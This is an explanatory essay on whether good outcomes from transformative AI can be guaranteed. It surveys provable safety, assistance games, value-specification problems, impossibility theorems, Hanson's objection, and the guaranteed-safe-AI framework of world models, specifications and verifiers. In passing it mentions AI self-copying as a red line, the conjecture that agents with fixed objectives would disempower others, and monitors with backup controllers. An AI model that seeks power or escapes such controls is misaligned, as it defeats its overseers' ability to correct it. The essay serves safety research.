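# Whether good outcomes from transformative AI can be guaranteed in advance

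## What would a guarantee of a good outcome be?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of the people who build, regulate or fear advanced AI want an assurance, before transformative AI arrives, that the society it produces will be good. It is hard to say what would count as such an assurance. It might be a theorem, a test result, a contract or a constitution.

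Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning: AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The threshold is blurry, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what a change of that size would involve. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. It matters more for guarantees that, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes, the definition identifies AI by its effects, while a term like superintelligence identifies it by its capabilities. A guarantee about transformative AI would therefore have to cover what happens to society, and facts about the machine alone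 can't fully settle that.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Merely competent systems, in large enough numbers, might transform a society without it.) *Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Definitions vary widely, and *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty for the alignment problem and related problems. Under a formal definition it takes from Worley, an AI A with utility function U_A is aligned with a human H with utility function U_H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). That is, whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, so does the AI. This definition includes only one human, so an AI could satisfy it perfectly while serving somebody whose plans are terrible for everyone else.

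As of late 2026, no AI system has changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but official research agendas already cover assurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Singapore's AI safety institute released in July 2026, has a separate heading for assessing loss-of-control risk.

### Where the demand came from

The demand for a guarantee and the doubts about it are both about as old as the field of AI safety. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI that, once advanced enough to make real-world plans, benefits humans and does not harm them. Before considering tradeoffs, he described a perfect Friendly AI as one that "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers". He also wanted safety margins like those of a bridge engineer who plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton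 trucks.

Some two hundred pages later, however, Yudkowsky wrote of what lies beyond superintelligence that "the risk cannot be eliminated". He also did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and that a court could check obedience to. In the end he asked that a Friendly AI be able to build a happier future if anyone or anything can, and that no other strategy would do better. That standard is far from zero risk, because the best available strategy can still fail most of the time. A later paper by his employer, the Singularity Institute, put the impossibility of guaranteeing the final outcome first among the key ideas of Friendly AI.

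Muehlhauser gave the fullest early warning, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the Singularity Institute under its later name.) His model case is encryption. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, and cryptographers called such systems "provably secure". The phrase promised too much, for several reasons:

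- Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The proof moves the doubt to another problem.
- Attackers need not respect the formal description of an attack. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an adversary who tricked the user into decrypting a chosen message would find the system much easier to break, and other attackers have read secrets from a computer's power consumption.
- Proofs contain mistakes. A digital signature scheme of 2007 came with a security proof; two years later other researchers broke the scheme and traced the failure to an error in a four-page argument.

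Muehlhauser applied this to AI. Even with a proof of friendliness, no one could be fully certain that the formal specification captured everything people care about, or that the proof was correct. He thought friendliness was much harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. He still wanted proofs because they offer more precision than any other method, and he added that an AI without one would definitely fail. That last claim is much stronger than his examples support.

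The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the demand its best-known name, "provably beneficial AI", which he was using as a title by 2017 for a set of slides (Russell, 2017, *Provably Beneficial AI*). In a 2020 keynote, described in ITU's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*, he argued that existing AI frameworks could not yet deliver it. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he said that provably beneficial AI requires "formal mathematical guarantees". He also asked what mathematical problem people could give a machine so that they are sure to be happy with the result, however well the machine solves it.

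Russell's candidate is the *assistance game*, in which a machine has to serve a human's preferences without knowing at the start what they are, and learns about them from what the human does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites a modest theorem that researchers have proved about such games. Under certain assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs (roughly, that it has not already ruled out what the human wants), a machine that solves the game has non-negative value to the human, which means the human can expect to be no worse off for having it.

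### What, how surely, and for how long

A guarantee here means a reason, available in advance, for a stated level of confidence that a stated outcome will occur, given stated assumptions. People who use the word can misunderstand each other if they have different confidence levels, outcomes or assumptions in mind.

Guarantees differ in how much they cover. The narrowest concern one system's behaviour. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. A wider guarantee would cover the absence of catastrophe. Russell proposes something close to this in a 2024 talk. He considers "safe" too general a property to prove, so he would have developers prove that their systems will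 not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists to build biological weapons. The widest guarantee would cover a good society, since a world in which no AI ever crosses a red line could still be miserable. These levels are easy to confuse. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call for AI whose benefits to society are "guaranteed", but they explain the word as meaning that AI systems must do what people want, which concerns the behaviour of the systems rather than the state of society.

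Guarantees vary just as much in strength. None can give certainty about the physical world, even for ordinary computers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the rowhammer attack, under the heading *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* A proof from the circuit diagram might establish that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell. But an attacker can rapidly rewrite the cells on either side, causing an electrical disturbance that flips the one in the middle. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes idealised transistors.

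The most a proof can establish is a conditional statement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write its general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Estimates of the probability that φ holds and the probability that the proof is correct give a lower bound on the probability of ψ. For example, if φ holds with probability 0.95 and the proof is free of error with probability 0.99, then ψ holds with probability at least 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.94.

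Other bounds come from data. Statistical learning theory offers results of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε", though Russell, Dewey and Tegmark caution that these mostly apply to unrealistically simple settings and need enormous samples even there. Higher stakes require lower bounds. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* observes that a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen is much more interesting than an estimate that it will do so 1% of the time. According to Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell puts the acceptable risk of human extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

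A guarantee also has to cover a period of time, which people tend to leave out. In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell asked how humans can keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than themselves. Suppose that an arrangement has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year. Its chance of surviving is about 0.90 over a century and about 0.37 over a millennium, and it goes to zero over an unlimited future. The same happens with any constant risk, however small, so for an arrangement to last forever, the yearly risk would have to keep shrinking fast enough that the total stays small.

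### Four kinds of assurance

People give each other assurances every day, and they do it in several quite different ways.

*Proof* derives a conclusion from assumptions. Encryption is an everyday example, since customers who pay bills online rely on mathematics that very few of them have read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework that tries to apply proof to AI by checking an AI system against a mathematical model of its surroundings.

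*Statistical evidence* is a record of past cases used to predict the next one. An airline passenger relies on the millions of earlier flights that landed safely, which works as long as her flight resembles them. The transition to transformative AI has no such record because nobody has been through one. Any statistics would have to come from something smaller or earlier, which may not resemble the transition.

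A structural engineer gives a *reasoned argument* when a family wants to remove a wall in their house. She measures the beams, looks up the strength of the timber, and explains why the remaining structure will hold up the roof, without loading the house until it collapses. Safety engineers call a careful version of this argument a safety case. Its weakness is that the engineer may have overlooked something.

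A *binding promise* is about how someone will act. If a third party holds a tenant's deposit, the landlord has a reason to expect an undamaged flat, even if he knows nothing about the tenant's character. That reason is only as strong as the enforcement. A promise is a *credible commitment* if others can check it and, when the time comes, its maker will still have a reason to keep it or someone can force him to.

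The kinds of guarantee often depend on each other. In his 2024 talk, Russell proposes hardware that won't run any software without a machine-checkable proof of its safety. The check is purely mathematical. But a developer with no interest in safety could buy other chips, so he also suggests that software be designed not to run on hardware that doesn't check. Someone still has to make sure that both the chips and the software follow these rules, which a proof about the software can't do.

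### Four conditions in a chain

Suppose someone wants the widest guarantee, a good society that lasts. This demand can be split into four conditions, though the split is a way of explaining it and not a result from the literature.

- **Behaviour:** AI systems do what their specifications require.
- **Specification:** the specifications require the right things.
- **Composition:** many such systems, along with the people and institutions that use them, make a good society.
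- **Durability:** that society stays good.

Engineers are familiar with the gap between behaviour and specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe it as the difference between "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and does exactly that by endlessly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The problem of composition is less familiar. Russell said in 2024 that machines which all play the assistance game should not interfere with each other, but that no one had yet properly formulated that claim, let alone proved it.

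With a vertical bar for "given", the conditions combine like this:

P(good) ≥ P(behaviour) × P(specification | behaviour) × P(composition | behaviour, specification) × P(durability | behaviour, specification, composition)

The product on the right equals the probability that all four conditions hold, and if they all hold, the outcome is good. The sign is "at least" because luck can also produce a good outcome. A system might ignore a bad specification and do something harmless, or a society might cope with AI that nobody specified well. Those cases add to P(good), but a guarantee can't rely on them because nobody can count on them beforehand.

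If each of the four factors is 0.9, the product is about 0.66. If each is 0.99, the product is about 0.96, and a product of 0.99 requires each factor to be about 0.9975. Three factors of 0.99 and one of 0.5 give about 0.49, so effort to improve the strong factors is mostly wasted while a weak one remains.

The factors are conditional because failures may occur together. A careless developer, for example, is likely to get both the specification and the behaviour wrong, so estimating the four chances separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. A cruder bound holds however the failures are related, since the probability that anything fails is at most the sum of the four separate failure probabilities. If each is 1%, the probability that all four conditions hold is at least 0.96, and if each is 10%, it is at least 0.6. To keep the whole chain's risk below one in 100 million by this bound,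 the four failure probabilities would have to average less than one in 400 million. Russell meant the one in 100 million figure for extinction, which is a far narrower failure than a disappointing society, and the whole chain doesn't need to meet it. Still, it is hard to imagine what evidence could support a number like that for composition or durability.

More often, one of the conditions will have no defensible number at all. In a lower bound, that condition counts as zero, which makes the whole product zero. A developer with a flawless proof of behaviour but no argument about composition therefore has a guarantee about some machines but not about the society that uses them.

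## What counts as a good outcome?

Three of the four conditions (specification, composition and durability) depend on what counts as good, so nobody can give evidence for them without a target that describes which outcomes count as success. If the target is vague, whoever gave the guarantee can always claim afterwards to have met it. Making the target precise forces people to say which outcomes they want, and they disagree about that.

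### Three targets

The least ambitious target is to avoid catastrophe, meaning that humanity doesn't go extinct or permanently lose control to hostile AI. This target has the widest support, because people with very different values mostly agree on what counts as a disaster. But it leaves out almost everything that makes a society worth living in. A permanent dictatorship that kept everyone alive would meet it. Catastrophe could be defined more broadly to include such a dictatorship, but each addition to the definition gives people something new to disagree about.

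A higher target is a decent minimum for everyone, which might mean enough food, physical safety, civil rights and some say in government. Governments have largely agreed on such a list, at least on paper. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, no state voted against it, though eight abstained. This target leaves out everything above the minimum, and it doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". If digital minds can suffer and come to outnumber people, a minimum for humans alone would exclude most of society.

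The most ambitious target is a future close to the best that humanity could achieve. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses a calculation to show how much the lower targets might miss. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, it will on average achieve 10% of the value of the best future open to it. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of that best value. Making the futures without a catastrophe as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. This comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, which needs a separate argument.

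People agree least about this target. A religious conservative, an environmentalist and a socialist would describe very different best futures. MacAskill thinks everyone should assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would rather aim for a *viatopia*, an intermediate society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

### The argument that a near-best future is hard to reach

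The argument for a number as low as 10% begins in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the same series. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia*, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%.

They use gambles to give these percentages a meaning. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. So a future that seems wonderful can only fall short of mostly great if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. That sounds absurd to many people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion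 isn't intuitive. (They add that a gamble can be better in this sense without anyone having the right to take it.)

The argument has four premises:

1. A single flaw can destroy much of a society's value, even if everything else goes well.
2. Wealth and freedom don't reliably remove flaws of this kind.
3. The value of a future therefore behaves more like a product of several factors than like a sum.
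4. On most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society will probably miss a mostly-great future unless people deliberately steer towards one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence that single flaws matter so much is mostly historical. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these things as wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Readers who disagree may see another flaw that serious. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and a cosmopolitan sees millions of children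 dying of easily preventable diseases.

To test whether wealth and freedom would help, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people do almost anything they like without harming others, there is no war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Even this society has to decide how to treat its digital minds. If people own them as they own software, vast numbers may live much worse lives than they could have had. If they get full rights, including the vote, their population may grow so fast that they soon control politics, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that in such cases "there is often no safe option". Choosing what kind of wellbeing to promote carries the same risk. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to friendship and achievement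 wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss, but a future full of blissful machines loses almost everything of value if friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

Suppose that the value of a future depends on ten factors, such as freedom, the treatment of animals and the number of people, and that it scores 80% on each. Its value is 80% of the maximum if the factors add with equal weights, but only about 11% (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107) if they multiply. If they multiply, the future must score about 93% on every factor to reach 50% of the maximum, and about 99% to reach 90%. One very low score also makes the product low, even when the other scores are high. In an example from the essay, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and one scores 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021.

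MacAskill and Moorhouse also let the factors vary at random between 0 and 1. The average score stays at 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product halves with each new one. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile has only 0.034, or about 7% as much.

These models illustrate the premise but don't support it, because they assume from the start that the factors multiply. The number of factors is also arbitrary. Someone who splits "freedom" into freedom of speech and freedom of movement, and scores each at 80%, lowers the result from 11% to 9% without changing anything in the world. And if the 80% is the chance of getting each factor right, the factors may be correlated, as the four conditions are. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of getting all ten right would be 80%, not 11%.

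### Fussy and easygoing views

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if less than about 1% of likely futures are mostly great according to it, and *easygoing* if many are. They mean the futures that are likely if humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

Additive views can set extremely demanding standards for a good outcome, depending on what they add up. Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing, with no upper limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on their view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the available value. To achieve most of that value, future people would also have to devote almost all their resources to whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, which is probably something very specific.

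If we instead add up ten separate factors, each with a maximum score, the future in the example still scores 80%. The case against this kind of view rests mainly on examples of single flaws that ruin everything, and these examples will only persuade people who already think those flaws ruin everything.

A view can also be easygoing if it puts a ceiling on value, so that a good enough future gets close to the ceiling without filling the galaxies. This works only if the ceiling applies just to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small compared with everything else that value rises almost in proportion to it.

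Even then, an outcome's value depends heavily on how good and bad things combine. For illustration, let f(x) = x/(1 + x), where one unit is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star. That utopia scores f(1) = 0.5. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars, and one part in 10²² of what it produces, about one star's worth, is bad.

- If f applies to the goods and the bads separately, the total is f(10²²) − f(1) ≈ 0.5. The giant civilisation is no better than the single small utopia.
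- If the bads come off first, the total is f(10²² − 1) ≈ 1, and the civilisation is close to perfect.

Only the calculation that subtracts first gives an easygoing view, and MacAskill and Moorhouse object that it lets tiny changes greatly affect the total value. If a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough good to cancel it out, the total is 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises it to 0.5. That is strange, but so is a rule by which one bad star in 10²² halves the value of everything, and intuitions about numbers this large aren't very reliable. The argument shows that it is hard to write a tidy formula for an easygoing view, not that such views are wrong.

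Moral views have no common unit of value, so someone who is undecided between them has to choose a common scale before averaging them, and that choice can change which option comes out best. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious option (a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% eutopia, 5% extinction) with an ambitious one (70% eutopia, 20% extinction, 10% dystopia). If they give every view the same gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future, the cautious option wins easily, and the ambitious one is much worse than extinction. If they instead set the scale by comparing the views in pairs, the ambitious option wins easily.

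The analysis covers only moral views on which any two prospects are comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is a substantive assumption, and several theorems give reasons to doubt it.

### Impossibility theorems

The best-known impossibility theorem, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns preferences. Suppose three equal-sized groups have to choose between settling space, staying on Earth and banning advanced AI.

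| Group | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Space | Earth | Ban |
| Homebodies | Earth | Ban | Space |
| Sceptics | Ban | Space | Earth |

Two out of three groups prefer space to Earth, two prefer Earth to a ban, and two prefer a ban to space, so majority voting ranks the options in a cycle. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society while also following any preference that everyone shares, ranking two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no single person the power to decide everything.

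Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that AI systems might escape Arrow's impossibility theorem, partly because Arrow's framework doesn't allow comparisons between different people's preferences. A system that could measure how much each person cares about each outcome could add up the amounts, though economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons mean anything.

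A harder problem remains even if a single person makes all the decisions. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems about populations of different sizes. The simplest one that Eckersley presents has four conditions, all of them "other things being equal":

- *Quality:* some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as every population whose members have very low positive welfare.
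- *Inequality Aversion:* take any welfare levels A > B > C, and any population at level A. There is a larger population at level C such that giving everyone in both groups level B would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
- *Egalitarian Dominance:* if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
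- *Dominance Addition:* adding people with positive welfare, and also raising the welfare of everyone who was already there, doesn't make a population worse.

No complete and consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four of these conditions, though each sounds mild. To see why, let 100 be very high welfare and let 1, 2 and 3 be very low but positive. Suppose that the population called Small below is one that must exist if Quality holds, and that 99 million is a large enough number for Inequality Aversion.

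| World | Population |
|---|---|
| Small | 1 million people at 100 |
| Mixed | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 |
| Equal | 100 million people at 2 |
| Raised | 100 million people at 3 |

Mixed is at least as good as Small, by Dominance Addition. Equal is at least as good as Mixed, by Inequality Aversion. Raised is better than Equal, by Egalitarian Dominance. So Raised is better than Small. This contradicts Quality, which requires Small to be at least as good as Raised.

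Familiar theories avoid the contradiction by violating one of the conditions. Total welfare, in millions of units, is 100 in Small, 200 in Mixed and in Equal, and 300 in Raised, so someone who maximises the total prefers Raised and violates Quality. Maximising the total leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Average welfare falls from 100 in Small to 2 in Mixed, so someone who maximises the average thinks Mixed is much worse, even though everyone in Small would gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.

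Eckersley argues that the theorem applies to AI systems because they usually optimize an objective function, which ranks every possible outcome against every other. The theorem already matters on a smaller scale, for instance in software that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time between patients. Learning the objective from people doesn't solve the problem. In Russell's assistance game, the machine has to learn what the human wants, but Eckersley worries that the human may have no consistent ranking for it to learn.

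The theorem is less of an obstacle to a guarantee than it seems. A guarantee needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, and people can draw one without ranking all the outcomes on either side. Setting a decent minimum is one way to do this. But the theorem becomes a problem again when a powerful AI system has to choose between outcomes that are all above the minimum.

### Ways around the theorems

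One option is to weaken or drop a condition, as philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. Another option is to apply the conditions only to population sizes that could really occur. That would help if the conditions conflicted only in enormous populations, but the example above involves just 100 million people.

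Another option is a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of outcomes can't be ranked, even as equally good. Eckersley proves that avoiding the contradiction requires dropping at least two of the four comparisons. If only Small and Raised are unranked, the other three steps still imply that Raised is better than Small, which ranks them after all. Leaving Mixed and Equal unranked as well removes the contradiction. However, an AI system facing an unranked pair then has no instruction about what to do. It could ask a human, pick at random or do nothing, but Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

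Designers could also keep complete rankings but make the system uncertain about which one is right. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of a violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. A system therefore can't consistently give each condition an 80% chance of being respected. Eckersley's general bound for a cycle of n steps is 1/n. More data can't remove this limit, because it follows from the conditions themselves.

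Eckersley sees an advantage in uncertain objectives. He conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. But an uncertain agent might still gather power to keep its options open or to fund research into what its objectives should be.

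### Judging the process instead

Perhaps a future is good if people reach it by a fair process, whatever it turns out to be like. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that AI designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, rather than for the true moral theory.

In a liberal-democratic version of this idea, AI should help meet basic needs, respect human and civil rights, and fit into democratic institutions. Its supporters worry that even perfectly aligned AI would give its operators enormous power, which some operator would eventually abuse. They would prefer AI that belongs to society across generations and resists capture by any one person, much as a constitutional court is independent of the current government.

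Judging an outcome by the process that produces it has an advantage for anyone who wants a guarantee, because people can inspect much of a process beforehand. They can find out who votes, who can appeal and who can remove a leader long before they know what anyone will decide. *No Easy Eutopia* does not count against this standard, because MacAskill leaves aside whether a great future has to come about in the right way.

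Fair processes can have terrible results. Countries with free elections allow factory farming, and neither animals nor future people can vote. Before the process begins, someone also has to decide who takes part, and if digital minds can copy themselves, that decision may determine every later vote. Under Arrow's theorem, any method of combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a social ranking violates at least one of Arrow's fairness conditions.

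A defender of the procedural standard can answer the point about Arrow fairly easily, because a society doesn't need a complete ranking of all possible futures, and its members can agree in advance on which imperfection to accept. A more serious problem is that a fair process can produce terrible results. The usual remedy is a list of rights that no vote can override, as in many constitutions. The standard is then no longer purely procedural, because somebody has to choose the rights first. Still, a fair process limited by such rights is a more promising target for a guarantee than a near-best future, since people can describe it now and could later tell whether they had it.

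### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people should demand an assurance about their successors' values, which no earlier generation had. In a short reply to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he argues that their fears have little to do with AI. Human capacities and values have changed faster and faster over history, so older generations increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, "with modest success". He calls anyone who insists on more than that, and wants progress to wait for it, a "value totalitarian", and says they would need a dangerous concentration of power to succeed.

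Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) describes AI systems more warmly, as literal descendants who will inherit human culture, including laughter, friendship, law and democracy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he adds that the usual case against AI applies equally to future humans. If nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, then nobody can predict what future humans will want, and people should fear them too.

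One reply is that shared biology limits how much human values can vary. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, someone named Katja puts this to Hanson, who answers that anthropology shows humans are highly plastic. Humans may be plastic in their sexual customs or religion, but that hardly shows that their values range as widely as those of all the minds engineers could build. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 reply also points out that people could call a nuclear weapon their "descendant" without owing it the tolerance they owe a child. Besides, developers can't avoid shaping an AI system's values, because any design they choose will lead to some values and not others.

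The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it proves little that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values, since almost any beings are glad to have the values they have, even beings who want to maximise suffering. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after full reflection. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then locking slavery in would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson thinks that values change mostly through competition and accident, and little through reason. If so, the Greeks might be horrified even after reflection, and people today should expect to feel the same about their own descendants. Carlsmith notes that this gives anyone who cares about the future a reason to want more control over it. He still finds such control uncomfortable, and thinks Hanson is right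 to raise the issue.

The objection is strong against guaranteeing a near-best future by today's standards, because that would mean controlling what later generations value. It is much weaker against guaranteeing a decent minimum for people who are alive when powerful AI arrives. Parents can't choose their children's religion, but the law can still stop the children from robbing them. Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AI systems in much the same way. Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted, since those incentives may stop working once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

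## Can an AI system be proved safe before it is used?

The boldest proposal for ensuring that an AI system will meet its chosen target is to require a mathematical proof before letting it act. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. In a talk a few months later, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, however clever the adversary.

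The plan doesn't require anyone to understand or trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, and then a small, simple program checks every step. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, puts such a checker at about 300 lines of code. If the checker rejects the proof, the AI's proposal doesn't go ahead.

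In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), Tegmark and Omohundro then joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to fit several proposals of this kind into one framework, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. They want better theory to make AI safer, as it did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

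### Three parts and a certificate

The framework has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a certificate, which other people can check, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

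More formally, let π be the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far.

- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The verifier V calculates ψ(π, m), or at least a range that contains it.

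The system has its guarantee if V(π, m) lies in a range that people have decided to permit, such as 0.999999 or more. The world model returns a *set* of distributions because designers are sometimes too ignorant to defend any single probability. (Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.)

Dalrymple and colleagues add three requirements. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, exaggerating the possible effects where it can't be exact. A specification must also be something the system can satisfy completely. "Make as much money as possible" wouldn't qualify, because the system could always try to make more.

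World models and specifications vary a lot in quality, and the framework ranks them by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges follow their intuitions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
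| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
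| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

The definition requires a world model and a specification, so level 0 on either scale does not count as a guarantee. World models can qualify at a lower level than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues treat Bengio's approach as a central example of the family, and they expect it to produce a level 2 model. For specifications, they count chips that work only in a permitted area as a partial success, though these need just a level 3 specification.

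Dalrymple and colleagues are strictest about verifiers, which have their own scale from 0 to 10. The lower levels are various kinds of testing. A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, which is little help to someone who has to decide by a deadline. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and report how much it hasn't covered. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and that bound is certain to be correct relative to the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. They say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10.

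### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery that keeps a small island's power grid close to 50 hertz. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) Let x be the deviation from 50, in hertz.

- **World model:** each second, the battery shifts the frequency by u and the customers shift it by d, so the new deviation is x + u + d. The model assumes that d is always between −0.05 and 0.05, and nothing else about the customers.
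- **Specification:** the deviation never exceeds 0.2 in either direction.
- **Verifier:** it has to show that the neural network controlling the battery meets the specification, whatever the customers do within their limits.

There are infinitely many possible futures, so the verifier tries to prove a fact about a single second that implies the grid will always stay within its limits. Suppose it shows that whenever x is between −0.2 and 0.2, the network chooses a u that puts x + u between −0.15 and 0.15. Customers can then change the deviation by at most 0.05, so it is still between −0.2 and 0.2 at the end of that second. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so a grid that starts within the limits never leaves them.

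The verifier still has to check the network's output for every x in that range. It can split the range into short intervals, calculate bounds on the output over each one, and split again any interval whose bounds are too loose. This works well for a small network with one input. The certificate is the list of intervals with their bounds, and the island's regulator can check it without trusting the company that trained the network.

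A real grid has far more variables, so nobody could write its certificate by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such certificates. Checking a certificate still takes little computation, even if finding it requires an enormous search.

If a power station failed, the frequency might shift by 0.5 in one second. The model would then be wrong, so the island's certificate wouldn't cover the failure. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to detect signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller that can take over. Switching off the main controller wouldn't be enough, because a grid without a controller isn't safe either.

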